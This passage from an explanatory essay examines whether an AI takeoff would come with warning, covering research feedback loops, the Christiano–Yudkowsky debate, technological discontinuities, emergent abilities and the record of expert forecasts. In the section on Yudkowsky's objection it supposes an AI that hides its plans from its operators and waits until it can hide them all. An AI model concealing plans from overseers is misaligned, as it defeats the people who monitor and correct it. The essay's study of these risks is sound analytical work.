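| 1.25 times | 3.8 | 15.2 | 2.1 times |
| 1.5 times | 6.3 | 12.7 | 2.9 times |
| 2 times | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5.4 times |
| 3 times | 12.7 | 6.3 | 57 times |

Waiting for the pace of progress to double uses up half of the available time. If researchers then spend six months checking the increase, 3.5 months remain and progress is more than five times as fast as at the start. If the check takes two months, 7.5 months remain and the pace is about 2.5 times the original. Checking may take even longer than six months, since Epoch AI reported a 2024 acceleration more than a year after it began.

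The model starts from full automation, so the months in the table come after the period in which AI takes over research piece by piece. Most of the warning would have to come from that earlier period, which the table leaves out, so these figures should not be read as a forecast.

An immediate eightfold jump at full automation, as in Davidson and Houlden's median forecast, would cut the 19 months to about 2.4.

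The last row of the table is unrealistic, because no real process could follow the curve that far. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested equations like this one only against growth of a few percent a year, and that some problems have to be solved in sequence however large the workforce is. If the generation time also has a minimum, as Ord expects, and that minimum is three months, then six months of checking would take up two rounds, which is serious but still leaves people some room to respond. The rows up to a doubled pace are easier to believe, because each doubling of software quality up to that point takes between two and five months. Those rows are enough to show that the pace of progress, on its own, is a late signal.

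### Growth that people notice late

A more pessimistic reply is that people will notice even smooth, measurable growth too late. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, also on the book's website, quotes a saying that one can only react to exponential change too early or too late. It gives the example of bacteria that double every hour in a dish. Nobody can see the colony for a day or two, but it covers the whole dish a few hours after it becomes visible.

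The arithmetic is right. If the colony becomes visible when it covers a thousandth of the dish, about ten hours remain, and someone who waits until it covers a quarter has two. But the observer is late because he relies on his eyes. A microscope that could detect a colony a million times smaller would give him another 20 hours. He could also use two counts an hour apart to calculate the doubling time and predict when the dish will be full. So the example is a good argument against waiting for visible effects, such as mass unemployment or a dramatic new product, but a much weaker argument that someone already measuring the growth would be caught by surprise.

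The saying is also too strong. If disinfecting the dish takes an hour, the person who first sees the colony has nine hours to spare. For AI, both the time left and the time needed to respond are uncertain.

The bacteria are easier to forecast than a takeoff because they double at a constant rate, so two counts are enough. In a takeoff, each doubling is quicker than the last. In Chan and colleagues' example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Someone who timed it carefully and assumed that the next eight would take as long would expect all nine to take more than 40 months. They take 17, so the forecast would be wrong by almost two years.

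If Anyone Builds It also objects that better measurement may not show which point on a smooth trend matters. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, and our ancestors' brains grew gradually. Somewhere along the way people became able to build a civilisation, but measurements of every skull would have shown only a smooth curve, with no sign of when that happened. The page suggests that AI may likewise lack one ability, perhaps long-term memory, and improve abruptly once it has it.

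People know which number to measure for the feedback loop, but they don't know what to measure for a missing ability. The two problems can also combine, because a new ability that made AI much better at research would strengthen the loop at once. A company that correctly measured the loop at 0.7 in the spring could be above 1 by autumn, with no values in between to show a trend.

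## Whether surprise requires a breakthrough

A missing ability that abruptly strengthened the feedback loop would be a breakthrough, meaning a new idea or method whose effect nobody could have predicted from existing trends. A takeoff without warning might seem to require one, because companies improve AI largely by putting more chips, data and researchers into methods they already understand. Those inputs grow fairly steadily and the results grow with them, so anyone can extend the trends to see roughly where they lead.

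The view is stronger if it also covers new ideas. The first version of a new method usually works badly. In a field where rival companies spend heavily, someone will probably build and sell that weak version well before anyone has a powerful one. A new idea could then cause surprise only if it was unforeseen and powerful as soon as it worked. Paul Christiano has made the best-known argument of this kind, although he allows for other kinds of surprise.

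### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay section by section. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power as the stronger one. The stronger AI would therefore arrive in a world that was already changing quickly.

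He also argues that if investors would pay a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth paying half as much to train one that could merely transform it, because the investors would have had six months of enormous profits. He thinks past AI applications have depended fairly little on single key insights.

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, a definition quoted by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of a little under 3% a year, compared with about 19% a year for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. Before the most extreme phase of a slow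 takeoff, people would therefore live through several years of faster growth than any large economy has ever had.

A slow takeoff in this sense is still fast. In the debate, Christiano described AI doubling the pace of the whole research field, then doubling it again six months later and again three months after that.

The test is also a poor source of early warning. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its trend until the world abruptly ends, because regulation and slow adoption hold back the economy more than a lack of technology does. He points out that designing a vaccine can take a day, while getting permission to sell it takes years. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe, but he conceded that this might come too late to help.

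Christiano himself named two ways a sudden takeoff could happen without a new idea. Spending on AI research could jump from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Or people could be unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then suddenly start. In both cases, the surprise comes from a decision about how much to use familiar methods.

### How often technologies jump

If slightly worse versions normally come first, big jumps should be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts tested this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, chose a measure for each, such as the length of the longest bridge, and extended the earlier trend. They expressed the size of a jump in years. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200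 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

AI Impacts researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve, or 32%, had a jump of at least a hundred years that was also clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend, and ten events caused all of these. The 32% figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers started with around ninety suggestions and picked cases that looked discontinuous (AI Impacts, 2019). A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies and suggests that perhaps a third of those would meet the stricter standard.

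The average trend in the AI Impacts study had a large, clear jump about once in a thousand years. At that rate, any given trend has about a 2% chance of one over twenty years. This supports Christiano's expectation of continuity, but it gives little evidence about whether jumps need breakthroughs. The ten events suggest that they often don't. The last column of the table is based on the history of each event in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020).

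| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Egypt's first colossal stone building |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's decision to build far bigger |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A technology already in use on land |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Another cable, after the first failed |
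| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 | Demand for a weapon to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft range finally long enough |
| George Washington Bridge | Bridge span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design and a busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | Newly discovered physics and a huge budget |
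| Intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rocket range finally long enough |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Temperature of superconductors | 140 | A new class of material |

Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor clearly depended on recent discoveries in basic science. Grace suggests that a gun like the Paris Gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly that far. The first plane to cross was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner.

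The missile is the most useful case, because people could have predicted the jump. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is already moving very fast when its engines stop. Anyone who compared the trends for rockets and aircraft could have worked out that the speed record would jump once rockets had the range to make the crossing. AI research could follow the same pattern. AI systems might get steadily better at running experiments but contribute little until they can finish a whole project without help, and then suddenly contribute a great deal.

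The size of the jump that the *Great Eastern* represented depends on the curve used for earlier growth. The jump was about 400 years if ships had been growing exponentially. But the growth of warships was closer to a hyperbola, the kind of curve that the growth model produces when returns to research effort are above 1, and on that curve the jump was only 11 or 13 years. Forecasters using the hyperbola would have been much more surprised by the following decades, because it predicted arbitrarily large ships by the late 1860s, and it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

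AI Impacts also looked at two AI trends and found no jump of ten years or more from AlexNet, the 2012 system that made neural networks the leading method for recognising images, or from any chess program between 1984 and 2018. The AlexNet comparison rests on only two earlier years of competition results. The ten-year threshold is also too high to rule out surprises in AI, which moves much faster than shipbuilding. A five-year jump would shock everyone who works on AI, but the study would not have counted it.

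### Three AI advances

Three of the best candidates for a breakthrough in modern AI show how much depends on the measure.

AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It was a jump in playing strength. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported that year that it had won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. Yudkowsky emphasises that this took only a small amount of new technology. Christiano replies that individual programmers wrote the earlier programs while DeepMind used a large team, and that the resulting jump was worth only a few years of progress. He predicted that a graph of playing strength against research spending would look smooth, but he said he didn't know the details, and neither man produced the data. If Christiano is right, people who knew how much DeepMind was spending on Go could have foreseen AlphaGo, but few outside the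 company knew.

Google researchers published the transformer, the most influential idea in modern AI, in 2017. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, it beat the previous best result by just over two points on a hundred-point scale, a good result but hardly an alarming one. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that researchers can plot graphs on which the design was not a big improvement over its competitors. Researchers had plenty of time to notice the transformer, since five years passed before chatbots built on it became famous. But someone who judged it by its first benchmark scores would have missed its importance.

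Reasoning models are harder to classify. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained by trial and error to work through a long chain of steps before answering. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, OpenAI's previous leading model solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. The ideas behind o1 were familiar, since researchers had shown by 2022 that models answer better if they write out their steps. OpenAI also reported that accuracy rose steadily as it put more computing power into training the model or gave it longer to think. So exam scores jumped, but people could extrapolate the new method's progress as soon as OpenAI published these results. On broader measures, the pace of progress appears to have changed in 2024.

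None of the three is a clear example of an idea that was unforeseen and powerful from the start. But steady progress has also surprised forecasters. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's review of two influential forecasts, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Both were close on company spending and the price of computing power, the inputs that are easiest to count, but they badly underestimated progress in algorithms, which ran at about 200% a year. Most of the ideas behind that progress were too small to have names.

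### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

Even when models' overall performance follows a trend, single abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly as models get bigger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In arithmetic, for example, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

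Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric produces most of the sudden jumps in ability reported in these models. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model scores only if all ten are right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it scores 0.1%. At 80% per digit it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. Gradual improvement on each digit therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

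Later results have revived part of the original claim. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tests, models do no better than guessing until their average error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even when the metric gives partial credit. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models that differed only in their random starting conditions, and found that some acquired an ability while others did not. In such cases, the chance that a training run succeeds rises smoothly with model size, but a company that trains one large model sees only whether that run succeeded.

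Metrics that give no partial credit are often the relevant ones for automating research, because a program with one wrong line may not run at all. AI could therefore become useful suddenly even if its underlying skill improved smoothly. Someone who knew which skill to track would still have warning from smoother measures. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave weaker models extra training on a task, which makes an ability appear earlier. In some cases, this let them predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

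### A surprise without a new idea

The main counterexample to the view that surprise requires a breakthrough uses only arithmetic. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI takes over half of the work, doing it almost instantly and at negligible cost. The other half still takes 50 days, so the project goes twice as fast. If AI takes over a share f of the work, people need 1 − f of the original time, and the speed-up is 1/(1 − f). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The speed-up is 10 when AI does 90% of the work and 100 when it does 99%.

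Now suppose AI's share of research work starts at zero and rises by one percentage point each month. Research reaches ten times its original pace after 90 months, and a hundred times just nine months later.

The share of automated work rises in a straight line, so someone who charted it could predict both dates. Forecasts based on the pace of research would be badly wrong. The pace doubles from 2.5 times the original in month 60 to 5 times in month 80, then reaches 100 times in month 99, even though no breakthrough happens at any point. Someone who assumed it would keep doubling every 20 months would expect it to reach only 10 times in month 100.

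Even someone tracking the share of research that is automated would struggle to estimate the pace of research as that share nears 100%, because small errors in the share then become large errors in the pace. If the true share is between 92% and 98%, research is between 12.5 and 50 times faster. Nobody measures the share to within a few points, and people don't agree on how to weight the tasks.

The rise could also be faster than one point a month. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. If AI's share of AI research rose steadily at that pace, the speed-up would go from 2 to 10 in about 18 months, then from 10 to 100 in about four months.

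The formula exaggerates the speed-up near full automation because it leaves out the time AI takes to do its share of the work. If AI does each task 30 times as fast as a person, the speed-up is about 8 when AI does 90% of the work, 23 at 99% and 30 at 100%. The speed-up no longer leaps at the very end, but it still roughly triples between 90% and 99%.

A more serious reply is that AI's share of the work won't rise in a straight line, because the last tasks are the hardest. If AI halves the remaining human share each year, it does 50% of the work after one year, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. The speed-up then doubles every year, which is fast but easy to extrapolate. New human tasks could also keep appearing. For example, when AI writes the code, people have more code to check and more experiments to choose between. If each month AI took over a tenth of the remaining human work and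 new human work equal to 1% of the total appeared, the human share would settle at about 10% and the speed-up at about tenfold.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, partly supports this reply. He observes that AI companies now add abilities one at a time. One supplier describes an engineer spending a week building a training exercise to fix a single observed failure in a leading model. Reed thinks AI gets good at what it can practise, and that most work has no record for it to practise on. An automated laboratory also can't easily measure real progress. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept on a popular programming test. So judging results could remain a human task for a long time.

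But Reed largely grants that AI research may be automated. He doubts that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. Code is his main exception to the shortage of practice material, and writing code is a large part of AI research. If he is right, and he calls parts of his case a guess, outsiders would have good warning of AI that can run companies or win wars, because it would first have to learn from use across the economy. They could still miss a rapid acceleration confined to AI research.

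Christiano offers another reason to doubt a leap at the end. He expects that by the time people leave a process completely, they will only have been improving its output modestly. That makes sense if companies can accept slightly worse work to avoid delays. If human reviewers were holding up everything else, a company could hand the reviewing to AI well before AI was as good as they were. Yudkowsky replies that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how programs overtook people at Go. In AI research, whether a company can remove people early probably depends on the task. It can skip a second human check of routine code, but if it skips human judgment about what to build next, it may waste an entire training run.

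Nobody knows which pattern AI research will follow. The straight line is an illustration and hasn't been shown to be realistic, but the reply is no better established. Surprise without a breakthrough only requires the human share to fall towards zero faster than the pace of research leads people to expect.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks a decisive idea may well come without useful warning, so the lack of a breakthrough so far is no reason for comfort. He accepts that historians will always be able to find a precursor, but argues that it need not have had a noticeable effect or come long before. He notes that an almost self-sustaining pile preceded the first nuclear reactor by only an hour.

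His main argument is that similar technology doesn't imply similar results. A system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability of a system with all 20. He says nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. Small differences can also change what an AI chooses to do. An AI that could hide only 95% of its plans from its operators would have reason to wait and act only once it could hide all of them. Observers would then see its behaviour change completely after very little change in its ability.

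Christiano answers that finding a missing technique often transforms a single project but rarely the best system in the field, because the leading teams have already found the easy gains. If an AI could improve itself enough to take off in a day, he argues, an AI built years earlier could have done so in a month, and its takeoff would have come first. This argument is persuasive if the earlier AI existed and someone was willing to run it. Yudkowsky replies that a feedback loop behaves very differently just below and just above its threshold, so the two AIs could be days apart.

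They also disagree about what human evolution shows. Yudkowsky takes the gap between chimpanzees and people as proof that a small change in design can greatly increase general ability. Christiano thinks evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies try to make every AI system as useful as they can, so they would find an early, weak form of such an ability. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because it shows only that AI might go differently. He has a point, but his own examples also show only what is possible. Bitcoin and the first nuclear reactor show that sudden success happens, but not how often, because a list of successes leaves out the failures.

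Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to advance their debate, partly because they couldn't agree on how to measure AI progress. Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis on a graph of it would be. Christiano suggested the computing power needed to perform a fixed task, or the quality of results from a fixed budget. Yudkowsky doubted that the first measure had anything to do with what matters.

Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky claimed to have been proved right by events Yudkowsky had not predicted. The later record slightly favours Christiano. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large effect on programming before any takeoff, which is roughly what happened. He was wrong, though, to expect rivals to erode the lead of the chip designer Nvidia. Yudkowsky's view is harder to score because he said he would have no right to be very surprised if OpenAI's coding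 model stagnated for five years or if it leapt ahead within two.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one clear test, described in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano put the chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano had written that losing the bet might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than smooth improvement with scale.

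This result seems too weak to justify so large a shift. A forecast of 16% gave it only twice the probability that a forecast of 8% did, and Christiano had said that neither of them held very careful views. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything it had solved. Google DeepMind's systems had come within one point of a gold medal in 2024, so gold was by then an obvious next step, although both men had thought it unlikely when they made their forecasts.

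## Why experts might miss or dismiss the signs

Christiano and Yudkowsky follow AI closely, yet both thought a mathematics gold medal unlikely about three years before AI won one. A measurable sign gives no warning if the experts who see it don't believe it, or if they believe it but keep quiet because their colleagues seem calm. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that experts will keep reacting in these ways until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. People would probably find it even harder to agree that AI had reached the takeoff threshold, because no test of a single system can detect it.

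### The argument that no alarm will sound

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms don't mean that there is a fire. Yet people who hesitate over smoke will walk out when the alarm rings. The alarm creates what philosophers and economists call common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody has to worry about looking foolish.

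Yudkowsky then argues that no AI milestone can create common knowledge of this kind. When a machine does something impressive, either AI has come much closer to general intelligence or the task needed less intelligence than people thought. The second has often been right, because the impressive tasks that machines master first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it mostly showed that a computer can win at chess with methods that are of little use elsewhere. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's success at Go more seriously because he thought its methods were more general. But a sceptic could explain that away too, and we have no record of other civilisations developing AI from which to learn how long AGI usually takes to follow a Go champion.

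Yudkowsky distrusts the reasons that leading researchers give for thinking AGI is distant. They say that they don't know how to build it, that their present work is extremely hard, and that the systems they use every day still make stupid mistakes. He argues that nobody knows how to build an invention until shortly before it exists, and that its date depends on what the best-informed people in the world know, which is more than most experts know. He also argues that the work is hard because of the limits of today's tools, which improve. In 2017 he estimated that one student could do in a week almost anything that the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier. Engineers will still find their jobs hard as tools improve, he says, because companies pay them to do what the tools can't.

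The last point has had a partial test. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so much of what their engineers found laborious in 2017 has become easy. The engineers have moved on to work that is still hard, as Yudkowsky would expect. But they remember what used to take them a week, which gives them a rough measure of progress. Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate of the feedback loop on reports of this kind.

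Yudkowsky's final premise is that confident long-range forecasts have no real model of progress behind them. He describes a panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One said that a robot would not be able to unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that AI would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether it can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores at the time were between 50 and 60%.

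The second panellist had offered this as a safe prediction, but it proved right by only about six months. The best systems still scored around 70% when the two years ended, at about the start of 2019, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reported 90% that July.

### Smoke in a waiting room

The social part of the argument relies on an experiment reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968). The researchers asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then fed smoke in through a vent and waited six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

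Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When students sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10% did. In a third version, three real participants sat together. If each had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups. According to a psychology textbook hosted by Central New Mexico Community College, someone reported it in three of the eight groups, even though smoke had filled the room by the end.

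The students may have been frightened and hidden it to avoid looking silly, which is the explanation Yudkowsky prefers, or each may have taken the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that Latane and Darley leaned towards the second explanation. If AI researchers are hiding their fear, an anonymous survey should reveal it, but if they have reassured one another, they will seem calm even in an anonymous survey. In a survey that Grace ran with others, the median machine-learning researcher gave advanced AI about a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, which is hard to reconcile with everyone in the field having been reassured.

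Later experiments cast doubt on whether an alarm solves the problem. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, people who heard a fire alarm were less likely to leave if bystanders stayed and more likely to leave if bystanders left. In *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition*, bus passengers stayed in their seats when smoke surrounded the bus and when a siren started. The first nine got up about 14 seconds after the siren started, once a recorded voice had told them to go to the nearest exit. So common knowledge of a possible danger may not be enough to make people move. They also want instructions, which warnings about AI often leave out.

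Much of this may not apply to a research field. The students had a few minutes, while AI researchers have years, publish their arguments and can make a reputation by spotting something first. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* cites a study in which experts relied less than untrained people on information from others. The effect of bystanders also seems to depend on how clear the danger is. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled the results of many experiments on whether people help in an emergency. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* reports that this analysis found a weaker effect in situations that people saw as dangerous. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* takes the same analysis to show that the effect does not hold in dangerous emergencies and can even reverse. On either reading, a group is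 most likely to do nothing when the danger is ambiguous, as it is with AI.

Researchers may do worse than the students in one respect, because the students lost nothing by leaving the waiting room. A researcher who concludes that AI is close to a dangerous threshold may have to give up a large salary and the work she likes best. The experiment, in which there was no real fire, is also no evidence about whether AI is close to that threshold.

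### Inventors who thought their inventions were far off

Yudkowsky also claims that five years before an important invention arrives, it often still seems decades away, even to some of the people who go on to build it. His best-known examples, Wilbur Wright, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Rutherford, support this claim less well than his essay suggests.

In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. He was recalling the remark seven years later, and the brothers' other accounts give the wait as a lifetime or a thousand years. He made the remark after a discouraging summer, when their glider had produced much less lift than the published tables predicted. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured lift, and in 1902 they flew a glider that they could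 control. Wright's pessimism therefore lasted months, and he had more than a year to get used to the idea of powered flight before he achieved it.

According to Yudkowsky, Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. In the physicist Leo Szilard's memoirs, the source of this story, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that they might die of it. Fermi's estimate seems reasonable because they spoke early in the year, before experiments had shown that splitting uranium releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. Fermi helped carry out some of those experiments within weeks. Yudkowsky also believes that in 1940 Fermi put nuclear power fifty years away, but he says he has lost the source.

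Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in a speech in Leicester in September 1933. Yudkowsky has him talking about fission, which nobody discovered until the end of 1938. Rutherford was thinking of the method he knew, firing particles at atoms one by one, which really was hopeless as a source of energy. The historian John Jenkin has argued that in private Rutherford took the possibility of atomic power seriously enough to advise a senior British official to keep an eye on it. Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper, was annoyed, and soon afterwards thought of the neutron chain reaction.

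All three men saw a real obstacle that new measurements or a new idea later removed. Wright and Fermi, who were doing the work, changed their minds quickly and well before they succeeded. Many outsiders still doubted the Wrights years after their first flight, and wartime secrecy hid Fermi's pile completely. The history therefore supports Yudkowsky's point about the gap between the best-informed people and everyone else much better than his claim that inventors themselves fail to see what is coming.

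He also chose famous mistakes as his examples. Plenty of experts have said "fifty years" and been right, and AI researchers have a long record of predicting advances too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

### Whether people wait for an alarm

Grace takes no position on whether an alarm for AGI will sound, but she doubts that people are waiting for one. In her experience, when a room starts to smell of smoke, one person mentions it casually, another agrees, a third goes to look, and concern builds. Fear of embarrassment slows this down but doesn't stop it. Her examples include the damage to the ozone layer and the first experiments that combined genes from different species. In both cases, she argues, people took precautions even though the evidence was ambiguous and no single event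 had made it acceptable to worry.

The process can take more than a decade. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published their warning about the ozone layer in 1974, and the United States banned most aerosols that used the harmful gases in 1978. Countries agreed on an international treaty only in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and that report was fairly close to an alarm. Biologists moved faster on genetic engineering, first expressing collective concern in 1973 and agreeing on restrictions in 1975. But they were a small group who could pause their own experiments, and the technology was not yet a large industry.

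So gradual concern can work, but thirteen years would be far too slow for a takeoff that lasts less than one, and even two years would be too slow unless concern had started to build well beforehand. Concern about AI has already started to build. The covid pandemic is a less encouraging precedent, because in early 2020 many governments had weeks of clear evidence from other countries and did little until their own hospitals began to fill.

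Grace also disagrees about why people obey fire alarms. She says many leave because a school or an employer has told them to, or because the noise is unbearable. Somebody decided in advance what the alarm would mean and who would have to go outside, so neither the person who wrote the rule nor the people who follow it look frightened. She suggests that people who want an alarm for AI should build one by choosing a measurable test, getting the relevant organisations to agree on what to do if AI passes it, and publishing how far AI is from passing it.

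This is a good answer to the problem of embarrassment, but it doesn't settle where to set the alarm. Yudkowsky expected that if anyone proposed a threshold, the next person would propose a completely different one. False alarms would also do more harm than they do with fires. Students who evacuate a dormitory because of burnt toast lose ten minutes, while a company that halts its main training run may lose its lead, so companies would have a strong reason to argue about whether the alarm was faulty.

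They also draw different lessons for people who are unsure what to do now. Yudkowsky thinks people who put off acting tend to keep putting it off. He noticed that people who planned to donate to his institute next year were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. Grace replies that the lack of an alarm is not in itself a reason to act. She recommends that people assess the evidence as it comes in and correct for the likelihood that their colleagues make it seem less worrying than it is.

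### Warnings from people in the field

Public warnings by respected people are closer to a fire alarm than any benchmark result is. Grace writes that Stephen Hawking saying AI is a problem is arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because someone else has taken responsibility for that judgment.

Two warnings from 2023 show how such an alarm can fail. In March, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but the people who could have carried out the pause did not sign, and no leading company announced one. In May, several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement proposed no specific action.

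The 2026 article by Chan and colleagues is more specific than either about the danger of a takeoff. It also partly serves as an alarm, because people who worry about a takeoff can now point to the Turing Award winners and company staff who wrote it, which makes the worry much less embarrassing than it was in 2017.

Experts still disagree about how near the danger is. The article puts AI below the threshold but probably approaching it, so both relaxed and worried readers can cite it to support their view. Reed was more sceptical in the same year. Outsiders who look to the companies for guidance also get mixed signals, because some of the article's contributors work for the companies that are trying to automate AI research.

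This is roughly the dispute that Yudkowsky predicted, but he may have got the timing of one part wrong. He expected that people wouldn't feel able to say in public that AGI was ten or fifteen years away until very shortly before the end. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he had abandoned his old estimate of thirty to fifty years or more, and many others were already giving short estimates by then. Either the social barrier fell earlier than Yudkowsky expected or the end is close, and we can't tell which just from the fact that people now speak openly.

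### The record of AI forecasts

Experts' forecasts often miss, as we would expect if they can't see what is coming. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned predictions from professional forecasters. They expected the best AI system to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The actual score was 50%, roughly what they had predicted for 2025.

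In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament that included AI specialists and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of about 9%, and the specialists gave them about 25%. The superforecasters' success at predicting elections and wars evidently did not help them much with AI.

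Even people who know about these errors can repeat them. Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast had underestimated progress in algorithms. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have a time horizon of about 24 hours, meaning it would complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. By March she had written that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

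Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, predicted that AI agents would score 85% on a standard test of software repairs by the middle of that year. The best score that August was about 75%. It also predicted 65% on a test of ordinary computer use, on which the leading systems then scored about 45%. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the measurable ones had been roughly two-thirds as fast as they expected.

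Forecasts for AGI have moved both ways. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was around fifty years away in 2020. By the end of 2024 it had moved up to 2031, and during 2025 it moved back to about 2033. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was about 45 years. Others were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their median answer was about 120 years. The second group had first estimated when several individual occupations would be automated, which may have pushed their final answer later, but people with a settled view of AI progress would not change it by 75 years for that reason.

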